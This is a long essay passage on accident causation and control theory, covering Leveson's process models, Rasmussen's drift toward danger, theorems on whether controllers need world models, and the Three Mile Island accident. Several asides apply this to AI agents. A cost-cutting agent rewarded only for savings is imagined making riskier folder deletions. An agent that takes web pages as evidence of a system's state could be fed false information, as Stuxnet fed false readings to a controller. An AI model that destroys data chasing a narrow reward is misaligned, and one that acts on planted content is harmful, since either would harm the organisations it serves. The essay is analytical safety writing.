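Some process models are wrong from the beginning. The United States lost a Milstar military satellite because of a typing error on a tape that the launch vehicle's computer used to calculate steering commands. The tape was effectively part of the computer's process model. The groups responsible for testing also had a wrong model of the testing, because each thought another group was testing the software with the actual tape when none was.

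Other models become wrong because the controller lacks feedback. At Cali, the cockpit display left out beacons that the aircraft had already passed, which helped keep the crew from realising that Rozo was behind them. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In some accidents and near accidents, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the pilots learned of the trouble too late to diagnose it.

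False feedback is worse than missing feedback in one respect, because nothing appears to be missing. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its software mistook sensor noise for a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, made a controller's model show centrifuges spinning more slowly than they were. In Leveson's account, the controller responded by ordering them to spin faster, which wore them out. An AI agent that treats web pages or messages as evidence about a system's state is open to the same kind of attack.

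A model can also become wrong because the process changes and the model does not. Leveson uses Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. Leplat was a French researcher. The first Ariane 5 rocket used navigation software from Ariane 4 but flew a different path, which broke one of the software's assumptions. The navigation system sent an error message, and the steering software treated it as flight data and sent the engine nozzles a wrong command. The rocket was destroyed shortly after launch. Leveson counts this as asynchronous evolution because the software had been correct for Ariane 4, but an engineer who thought of Ariane 5 as a new rocket could equally say that its model was wrong from the start.

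Her 2026 paper describes a longer case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting a unit after replacing the catalyst pellets in its reactors, and they warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene. Earlier tests had shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the equipment that burns off waste gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

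Two safety constraints conflicted here, because the outlet had to be closed to keep liquid out of the flare and open to keep the pressure down. As at the English plant, a protective action that followed its specification made matters worse.

The operators added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They expected pressure fluctuations and alarms, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. A program in their place could have calculated that rate from successive readings. But the reactor had too few sensors to detect its hot spots, and the program would probably have relied on the same outdated assumption about the catalyst as everyone else. Its best chance would have been to search Shell's records for similar reactions, which had occurred at other plants without causing an explosion. It could have found them only if someone had entered them,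 and Leveson could not tell from the accident report whether anyone had.

### Two controllers and one process

Even if each controller has a reasonable model, problems can arise where their responsibilities meet. Leplat distinguished between boundary areas, where two controllers run neighbouring processes, and overlap areas, where both act on the same one. At a steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working, and the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

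Overlap produced a different error in an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India. The pilot switched off his flight director, a device that guides the crew, and assumed that his co-pilot had done the same. If both had been off, the engines would have automatically held the aircraft's speed. With one still on, selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a different mode, which contributed to the crash. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Either set would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. The shooting down of two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994 involved both kinds of area.

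Leplat cites a steel industry study in which 67 per cent of the technical incidents that damaged equipment happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these were a small part of all activity areas. Shared work may be more dangerous, but other differences between the areas could also explain the figure. For example, the shared areas may be where the heaviest machines and vehicles operate.

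Companies that use several AI agents will create areas of unclear responsibility unless they assign duties carefully. If one agent deletes old files and another maintains the recovery procedures, each could reasonably assume that the other checks whether the procedures still work.

### Sensible decisions and the drift towards danger

As in the Zeebrugge ferry accident, people in these cases usually made sensible decisions with the information they had, but didn't notice the dangerous side effects elsewhere. Leveson explains how such decisions accumulate by drawing on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who worked for many years on nuclear plant safety.

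Rasmussen argued that people under pressure to be productive look for cheaper and quicker ways to work. A shortcut that does no visible harm becomes normal practice, and people then take further shortcuts from there. The organisation gradually moves towards the boundary of safe operation, until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour takes it past that boundary. Rasmussen thought that major accidents often come from this migration. Perrow would attribute the same accident to a coincidence of small, independent failures, whereas Rasmussen would say that cost-cutting had already weakened all the defences, so almost anything could have set it off.

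The drift is hard to notice because a dangerous practice usually turns out well. Suppose a shortcut causes an accident once in 200 uses. The chance of no accident in the first hundred uses is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent, so most groups that use it a hundred times will see no accident. Leveson gives the example of her husband, who always fills the car's tank before coming home, so she stops checking the fuel gauge. One day he does not fill it, and she is stranded. His reliability had taught her that she did not need to check, which was true only as long as he kept filling the tank.

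Leveson explains the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 partly by the delay between reductions in safety work and their consequences. NASA had promised up to 24 flights a year, and its shuttle budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. After declaring the shuttle operational, managers reduced several safety groups. Because no accident followed for some time, the reductions looked harmless, which misled managers and encouraged further reductions.

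According to Leveson, operators often cannot find the boundary of safe operation except by crossing it. But Rasmussen thought that the drift towards it could be predicted and perhaps controlled, since the search for efficiency is not random. Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind a system's safety analysis and checking regularly whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, this would have meant checking whether the catalyst had changed. Such checks show when a plant has left the conditions that people have analysed, though not where the boundary lies. They work only for assumptions that somebody has recognised as assumptions.

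An AI agent told to cut costs would carry out Rasmussen's search much faster than a department could. If its only feedback were the money saved and any error messages, every harmless deletion would count as evidence for making the next one.

### How complete a model must be

Leveson considers incompleteness the most common flaw in process models. An incomplete model does not define suitable behaviour for some state the process can reach, or for some disturbance. She accepts that no model is complete in an absolute sense and asks only that it be "complete enough that no safety constraints are violated" when a controller uses it.

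This limits what the agent has to know. To delete a folder safely, it needs to know whether anything depends on the folder and whether the deletion can be undone, but it does not need to understand the whole company. If the company keeps deleted files for three months and tests its recovery procedures every month, the agent can safely know even less, because someone would notice a mistake while it could still be reversed.

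However, engineers can apply the standard only to constraints they have identified. The programmers of the English reactor could have checked their work against every instruction they had and found it complete. Leveson's method of starting from the loss helps, because someone who begins with the temperature limit does not need to foresee a gearbox fault. They only need to ask in which states the temperature would rise if every setting stayed the same.

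Moerdijk is a harder case. Its designers knew that the pressure had to stay within limits, and they had installed relief valves and a flare. But everyone believed that the reaction was impossible, so checking the operators' model against the designers' would have found no disagreement. People can judge whether a model is complete enough only by comparing it with something more trustworthy, such as a new test of the catalyst. Perrow's doubt that people can recognise the important connections in advance therefore still applies to cases like this one.

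In *Safety III*, Leveson writes that engineers can usually prevent a large number of accidents but not all, and that when they cannot control a hazard, society faces a difficult decision about whether to build the system. This view is closer to Perrow's than her criticism of him suggests, although he would expect society to face that decision far more often.

### Is it a finding or a definition?

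In 2004, and again in 2011, Leveson wrote that accidents, and system accidents in particular, "most often result from inconsistencies" between controllers' models and the actual state of the process. By 2020 she had written that accidents in complex systems "often" result from such inconsistencies, and in 2026 that software and human-related accidents "may also occur" when a model is wrong. She gives no count of accidents with any of these statements, so the weaker wording is better supported.

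Counting accidents could not test Leveson's broader claim, that accidents come from inadequate control. *Engineering a Safer World* lists what must have happened if there has been an accident: a controller did not give a necessary command, gave it at the wrong time, stopped it too soon or gave an unsafe one, or the process did not carry out a correct command. The list covers every possible accident. If an unprecedented storm floods a plant, for example, the controls did not enforce the constraint that the plant stay dry. Since no accident could count against the claim, it is a definition of an accident rather than a finding about accidents.

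The claim about process models could be false, because a controller with an accurate model may have no time or means to act, or may knowingly take the risk, like the owners in what Perrow called calculated-risk accidents. But a model includes the ways in which the process can change, so an accident that surprised someone who could have prevented it almost always implies a flaw in that person's model. And if a manager knew of a danger but thought it unlikely, one analyst might call the model wrong and another might call the decision reckless, so the proportion of accidents attributed to wrong models would depend on who classified them.

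Flawed models may also be common when nothing goes wrong. If no model is complete, an investigator who examined an uneventful day would find flaws too. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had no indicator light for the bow doors on the safe voyages either. To support "most often", researchers would have to define a wrong model beforehand and apply that definition to both accidents and comparable periods without accidents, preferably without knowing which was which. Leveson's claim does not rest on such a comparison.

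An obvious objection to STAMP is that anyone can redescribe any accident in its terms afterwards. Leveson makes a similar point about the rival chain-of-events account, writing in 2020 that it can describe any accident but greatly oversimplifies the causes. In the same paper she criticises the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel for explaining accidents by saying that something has gone wrong, which she calls a truism. Explaining an accident only by saying that control was inadequate is open to the same criticism.

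In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson describes accident models as filters that can narrow or widen the range of causes investigators consider. She offers STAMP as one model and says that others are possible. On this view, people should judge a model by whether it leads them to causes they would otherwise have missed, so it is not a flaw if a model fits every accident.

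Leveson illustrates her argument with the Cali crash, listing seven explanations for why the pilot typed R, among them haste, the mismatch between chart and computer, poor training, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is enough to explain the step from one event to the next, so an investigator following a chain of events could choose one and stop. A STAMP analysis places each of the seven at the level of control where it arose. This helps anyone trying to prevent the next crash, but listing more factors does not prove that all of them mattered. Leveson also found that thorough accident reports already contained the information she needed, so in those cases STAMP organised the facts rather than uncovering them.

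A fairer test is whether the approach finds a danger before investigators have explained it. Leveson (2026) reports one such comparison, by Jamal and colleagues (2022), at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team examined it with HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers consider what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions departed from their intended values. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve that needed to close during a certain kind of shutdown, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, later identified the problem using STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

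The result favours STPA, but it comes from a single plant that had already had an accident HAZOP missed. HAZOP was therefore certain to do badly on that accident. Any dangers that HAZOP had caught and STPA would have missed were not counted, because they never became accidents. The authors also appear to include John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Leveson says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning, and that the industry needs better tools for software and complex design "even if the answer is not STAMP".

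## Mathematical results on what a controller must model

Leveson's requirement that a controller have a model of its process comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A mathematical proof can partly settle whether a controller needs such a model, because it applies to every controller that meets its assumptions, including ones that nobody has built. The proof's value depends on the definition of a model it uses and on whether a real plant or company meets its assumptions.

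### The law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, considered how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose that 12 different disturbances can affect a process, and that the controller sees which one has occurred and chooses one of 4 responses. Suppose also that any single response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. The controller must use at least one response for 3 or more disturbances, so at least 3 different outcomes remain possible, however well it chooses.

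The controller can sometimes achieve this minimum. For example, suppose a system has disturbances numbered 0 to 11 and responses numbered 0 to 3, and the outcome is the disturbance minus three times the response, wrapping around so that 11 comes before 0. A controller that uses response 0 for disturbances 0 to 2, response 1 for disturbances 3 to 5, and so on, always gets outcome 0, 1 or 2. To get the same outcome every time, it would need 12 responses.

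Under the law of requisite variety, the number of outcomes is in general at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of notes on Ashby's chapter, states the law in logarithms: the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses.

A page called *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that variety can also fall without a controller. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet it usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. This does not refute the law, because the law assumes that one response cannot lead from many different situations to the same good outcome, and the bacterium's responses can. A storage tank between two parts of a plant similarly turns many different interruptions into the same steady supply. Such slack, which Perrow finds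 missing in tightly coupled systems, reduces the number of responses a controller needs.

A controller must also tell disturbances apart. Suppose the controller above has all 12 responses but sees only a warning light, which is on for 6 of the disturbances and off for the other 6. It can choose only one response for each state of the light, so at least 6 outcomes remain, however many responses it has.

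### The Conant–Ashby theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that a successful controller, which they call a regulator, needs a model of the system. The system is in some state, the regulator chooses an action, and the two together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, but if one of them occurs 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

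To prove the theorem, suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes opens a valve and sometimes closes it, with different outcomes. It could then choose the action with the more common outcome slightly more often. This would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, but the best regulator already has the lowest possible entropy. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it loses nothing by always choosing the same one. The simplest of the best regulators thus follows a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

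Leveson requires much more than a mapping from states to actions. The list "cold: heater on; warm: heater off" would qualify as such a mapping, although it contains nothing about how a room warms up. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the mapping can even assign the same action to every state, which they do not accept as evidence of a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the definition of a model is broad enough to include systems that do not use one. John Wentworth, in the post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

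The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. They also judge a regulator by how predictable the outcome is, so one that always let a reactor overheat to exactly the same temperature would count as perfect.

The paper's discussion of feedback is more useful for Leveson's purposes. A cow's brain reacts when its blood cools, but by then its temperature has already dropped. Its skin detects cold air earlier, so when researchers blow icy air past a cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby conclude that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, whereas one that observes the causes of disturbances can be. An AI agent that learns of its mistakes only from error messages has the same limitation, because it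 can respond only after something has gone wrong.

### Repairs to the theorem

According to Wentworth, the best regulator does have to construct a model if its information must pass through a bottleneck. For example, an operator who knows what problem the next shift will face can leave a note with a single instruction. If the problem could be any of a hundred, the note has to describe the state of the plant. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original setting to regulators that observe only part of their environment.

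Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, including one that cannot observe its whole environment. They assume that time moves in steps and nothing happens at random. A regulator is successful if it and its environment can remain within acceptable conditions indefinitely. For a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer can list the temperatures that may occur while the heater is on and those that may occur while it is off. The observer can treat these lists as the thermostat's beliefs, and the theorem guarantees that the beliefs change consistently as the thermostat receives new readings.

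This theorem is general because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop successfully regulates a door by holding it open. An observer can attribute to the doorstop the belief that the door is in an acceptable position, but the doorstop has only one state, so this belief never changes as a detective's beliefs do with each clue. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer chooses the interpretation, and that the same system may have several. A controller's success in keeping one process steady is therefore weak evidence that it knows much about that process.

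### Coping with change

More recent theorems assume a more capable controller. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent that makes good decisions after its environment changes must have a causal model, which records which variables influence which others and how strongly. A causal model contains more than correlations. An alarm and a high pressure may always occur together, but only a causal model shows that silencing the alarm will not lower the pressure.

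"Robust agents learn causal world models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes the best decision after every change in a broad class, anyone who knows its decisions can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its payoff. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, or making such changes with a given probability. The theorem fails only in finely tuned cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximate causal model can make nearly the best decisions after these changes.

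The proof uses the point at which an agent's prediction changes. Suppose the agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether the water flow into a condenser is adequate. Someone switches on the pump, then either blocks the pipe or leaves it alone, and the agent is told the probability of each. The agent should predict adequate flow only if the overall chance of it is above one half. If its prediction changes when the chance of an unblocked pipe is 0.625, the flow through an unblocked pipe must be adequate with probability 0.8, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A similar test with the pump off shows how much the pump affects the chance of adequate flow.

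In this example the agent only predicts. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the part of the environment that determines its payoff, so it does not cover a controller that opens a valve. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions that do alter that part of the environment.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This was not true at Moerdijk, where the operators did not know that the new catalyst could react with ethylbenzene. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption and considers agents that have to work out their situation from their own history, so any model they have must be in their memory.

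The model covers only what influences the agent's payoff. If a company rewards an agent only for the storage costs it saves this month, the agent can maximize its reward without knowing that recovery procedures exist.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with many goals in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent must achieve a goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's probability of achieving it, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

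If an agent is good enough at achieving goals, anyone can provably extract a world model from it by asking it to choose between goals. Suppose a command closes a valve with an unknown probability p. The agent can aim for the valve to close at most r times in 100 attempts, or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If p is 0.8, closing more than 50 times is almost certain and closing more than 95 times is almost impossible. As r increases, a good agent therefore switches from the second goal to the first when r is near 80, and this switching point reveals p.

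For an agent that can handle goals up to depth n, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table gives this limit for an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent.

| True probability | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |

Even the shorter goals guarantee a useful estimate of the common event's probability. For the event with one chance in 1,000, the permitted error at depth 101 is almost five times the probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still stay within that error. Richens and colleagues note that a limited agent need not learn such rare events. This matters for Perrow's system accidents, which start from combinations of failures that hardly ever occur.

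An agent that needs to succeed only at the next step does not reveal how likely each action is to work, even if it always chooses the best one. To close a valve, for example, it has to know which command is more likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose the same command whether the two commands worked 90 and 60 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents always failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

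Several assumptions limit the result. The agent must see the full state of the environment, and the probabilities of moving between states must stay the same. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible harm such as a reactor explosion or the permanent loss of a folder. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

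### When the agent cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of the state and sometimes act at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent can choose one and then achieve it by moving at random. It needs to know the probabilities only to make that choice.

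The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state, and an agent may achieve such a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. He also suspects that adding a penalty for taking too long could make the theorem false, which matters for tightly coupled systems, where time is limited.

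*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives a weaker requirement for agents that observe only part of their environment. An agent that does well on average at betting on the results of its actions must be able to predict those results, except where the odds are close to even. But even perfect bets don't provide enough information to reconstruct everything the agent would need to predict its future observations. Reconstruction requires further assumptions, which may hold in restricted tasks that can be reset and have a limited number of steps.

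The difference matters for the agent deleting folders because a company would probably judge the agent by costs and error messages, and a dependency may not show up in either.

### The Manhattan taxi test

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether good performance implies a good model. They trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the next turn on routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, others from shortest routes with some noise, and others from random walks through the streets.

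The networks gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from those directions bore little resemblance to Manhattan. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers closed a few streets and forced detours.

One of their measures tests whether a network can distinguish two routes that end at different intersections, where a certain turn is legal after the first route but not after the second. A network with a correct map should treat the turn as possible only after the first. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which reuses the test, counts a turn as possible if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent. A network can predict the next turn well on ordinary routes and still fail this test, so a bad map can go unnoticed.

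In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. The network predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to other physics problems, it did not apply Newton's laws.

Later researchers have questioned whether the map was at fault. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines the network trained on random walks and finds a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Altering this map changed the network's directions, so the network was using it. The mistakes may instead come from how the network tracks its position or chooses a turn. In Leveson's terms, it may have the right relationships but the wrong current state. The finding applies only to this network, which had seen many more unusual routes than one trained on shortest routes.

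Results also depend on the design of the network and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses 48 layers, because deeper networks track a position more easily, and reports large improvements from the added depth. It also excludes test journeys that require planning further ahead than in training, so that planning errors are not mistaken for errors in the map.

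The original result is consistent with the theorems. In the 2025 framework, reaching an address is a goal of depth one, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The network also failed when streets closed, so it was not the robust agent that Richens and Everitt describe. It is therefore risky to infer a good model from a good record under normal conditions, which is often the only record a company has.

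### A model as fine as the goals demand

None of these theorems requires a controller to model the whole system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Leveson's standard is similarly that a model be complete enough for its controller to keep within the safety constraints. The theorems also show that how much is enough depends on the goals and on the changes the agent must cope with. An agent that reliably restores services after many kinds of outage must know more about recovery procedures than one that only deletes files.

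Designers can use this to test an agent on goals that depend on the connections they care about, including goals it will rarely have to pursue. In simple environments they could also extract the agent's model, as Richens and colleagues propose, and compare it with the plant. But designers have to name the states involved, so they would still miss a connection that nobody had recognised, such as the one through the pump room of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*.

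A controller's environment includes the actions of other controllers. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed probabilities, so it applies only while those controllers behave stably. Conant and Ashby's theorem can accommodate slow changes, but the regulator's mapping must then change with them.

An agent also cannot contain a complete model of several others that are as complex as itself. *Look Back* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a group of equally capable agents, where each agent's rewards also depend on what the others do. As the group grows, an agent finds it harder to work out the effect of its own action. A model's task is much harder if it has to predict what all the others will contribute than if it can observe what they did. With a shared record of which programs have started reading which files, the agent deleting folders would have much less need to predict what colleagues and other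 agents will do, provided that everyone's changes appear in the record before it acts.

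## The Three Mile Island accident of 1979

Perrow's theory grew out of an accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. More than half of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny, and Perrow wrote a paper for it on the organisations involved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, investigated separately. Little radiation escaped. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

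### How the reactor was cooled

The reactor had two separate circuits of water. In the primary circuit, pumps pushed water past the hot fuel in the core and then through the steam generators, where it gave up its heat. This water was far above its normal boiling point, and only high pressure kept it liquid. In the secondary circuit, feedwater pumps sent other water to the steam generators, where it boiled. The steam drove a turbine, condensed back into water and returned to the steam generators. If either circuit stopped, heat would build up in the core, even after the chain reaction had ended.

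The pressuriser, a tank connected to the primary circuit, normally held water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. Heating or cooling the steam controlled the pressure in the whole circuit. The steam also cushioned the pipes against shocks when a pump started or a valve closed. Operators were trained to avoid letting water fill the tank, which they called "going solid", because without the steam a shock could break a pipe. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened when the pressure rose too high. If it leaked, operators could close a second valve on the same pipe, the block valve.

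The vessel containing the core had no water gauge. The NRC explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. Operators watched the water level in the pressuriser instead and assumed that if there was water there, the core was covered too. That inference is sound as long as there is no steam elsewhere in the circuit.

### The first eight minutes

At about 4 a.m. the main feedwater pumps stopped. The NRC leaves open whether the cause was mechanical or electrical. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, the Ohio University course review, attributes the failure to a leak of perhaps a cup of water from a seal in the purification equipment, which produced a false control signal. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and the relief valve opened, as it should have.

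Emergency feedwater pumps started within seconds. An operator checked that they were running and believed water was reaching the steam generators. But the valves on both emergency lines were closed, because somebody had shut them during maintenance two days earlier. The control panel had a light for each valve, but a repair tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other. After eight minutes the operators found the closed valves and opened them. Kemeny's commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the confusion.

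The relief valve mattered much more. Within about 13 seconds the pressure had fallen enough that the control system commanded the valve to close, but it stuck open. The light on the panel depended on the command rather than the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve was closed while cooling water escaped through the top of the pressuriser.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps that inject cold water into the primary circuit. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser climbing and, about two and a half minutes later, cut the flow sharply. They thought the circuit was overfilling, but it was losing water. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, towards the open valve. The gauge showed the pressuriser's level accurately, but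 it misled the operators because they were using it to judge how much water was in the core.

### The next two hours

Other instruments gave better evidence of the leak. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, which the plant's procedures listed as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators knew that a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so they were used to high readings there, and they thought some of the heat remained from the valve's brief opening at the start. An alarm also indicated that water was collecting in the bottom of the reactor building. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

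Operators tend to fit new alarms into an explanation they have already settled on. Perrow observes that operators without an explanation may suspect the alarm itself, and that they are often right, because dials and circuit breakers malfunction even on ordinary days.

More than an hour into the accident, the pumps that circulated the primary water began to vibrate because steam had mixed with the water. The operators correctly believed the vibration could damage the pumps, and they switched off the last of them at 5.41 a.m. They expected the water to keep circulating by itself as it warmed and cooled. But steam blocked the flow, and the core lost the mixture of steam and water that had kept it from overheating. The water level dropped below the top of the fuel, but no instrument in the control room displayed that level.

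The operators closed the block valve at 6.22 a.m., and the leak stopped. *Accidents, Normal* credits the insight of a new arrival, and says that without this person the whole core might have melted and breached the containment building. One operator gave Kemeny's commission a less clear account. He testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing the valve, but also that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. Newcomers may well find it easier to drop the first explanation because they have not spent two hours acting on it, but this testimony is weak evidence for that.

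By then about 32,000 gallons had escaped, roughly a third of the coolant. Reviews cited in a National Academies book found that the water in the core began to rise slowly over the next half hour. The operators still did not know how badly they had damaged the fuel. Its zirconium casing had reacted with the steam and released hydrogen, some of which burned that afternoon in the containment building. The pressure there jumped to about half the building's design pressure. The instruments recorded the jump correctly, but some staff attributed it to an electrical fault.

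### Four failures

The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow counts four failures and argues that the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone.

| Failure | If it had happened alone | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Main feedwater pumps stop | Emergency feedwater takes over | Operators knew at once |
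| Emergency feedwater valves left closed | No effect until an emergency | Two lights, one under a tag |
| Relief valve sticks open | Operators close the block valve | A sensor on the valve |
| Light indicates that the valve is closed | No effect while the valve works | The same sensor |

According to *Accidents, Normal*, three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, which must be the light. This fits Perrow's argument about added safety equipment, because without the light the operators would have had less reason to be sure that the valve was closed.

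Perrow's count of four failures is open to question. A week after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six human, design and mechanical failures, based on preliminary information. Perrow leaves out the operators' decisions because they did what their training told them to do. If the commission was right about the eight-minute delay, the closed feedwater valves also contributed little to the physical damage. They still belong in Perrow's account, because they occupied the operators during minutes when the relief valve was the real problem. In that case, the failures interacted partly through the operators' attention, so an engineer studying the pipes would not have found the interaction.

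### A false model of the reactor

In Leveson's terms, the operators' process model was wrong in two ways. They thought the relief valve was closed, which was an error about the system's current state. They also thought a full pressuriser always meant a covered core, which was an error about a relationship within the system. Better feedback about the valve would have corrected the first error. The second came from their training and the design of the control room, so every crew with the same training and instruments was likely to share it.

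The two readings lead to different remedies. On the control reading, a sensor on the valve would probably have let the operators end this accident within minutes by closing the block valve. A water-level gauge for the reactor vessel, or training in how steam can raise the pressuriser level, would have protected the core against other leaks too. Perrow's reading leads to redesigning the plant or giving up nuclear power. In 1981 he called the industry's new training, better equipment and modified designs "useful, if minor, steps".

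The reforms that followed mostly fit the control reading. The NRC lists, among others, better instruments and controls, new operator training, more reliable relief valves and emergency feedwater systems, and programmes for sharing operating experience between plants. It says the reforms reduced the risk to the public, though it is partly judging its own work.

The control reading explains this accident more simply. But the vessel gauge was missing for a reason that looked sensible, and a control engineer who recommends one now has the benefit of hindsight. Perrow asks how many other gauges are missing from plants that have not yet needed them.

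A program in the operators' place would have received the same light signal and pressuriser level, but it might have done better by combining other readings. For example, water at 300 degrees Celsius stays liquid only above about 85 times atmospheric pressure. A program that compared the coolant's temperature with its pressure, both of which were available in the control room, could therefore have detected that the water was boiling. But if its designers had given it the operators' rule about the pressuriser, it would have cut back the emergency water sooner than the operators did.

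AI agents often depend on signals like the valve light. When the agent that deletes unused folders asks another program to copy a folder to an archive first, the reply may mean only that the program received the request. If the copying then fails, the agent deletes the original, wrongly assuming that a copy exists. To detect the failure, it would have to check the archive itself, which is equivalent to having a sensor on the valve.

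### Davis-Besse and the unheeded warning

Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, argued at a press conference two months after the accident that a single valve had failed, that the plant had the means to cope, and that the operators had not followed the correct procedures. Perrow calls this kind of accident "discrete" and observes that owners like the label because it implies that they can fix the fault and keep the system.

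Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, rejects both Perrow's explanation of the accident and the view that operators were to blame. He argues that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain this accident, as they do many other disasters. Perrow's theory seemed to fit relatively few accidents, and Three Mile Island was its model case, so losing that case would seriously weaken the theory. Hopkins adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well.

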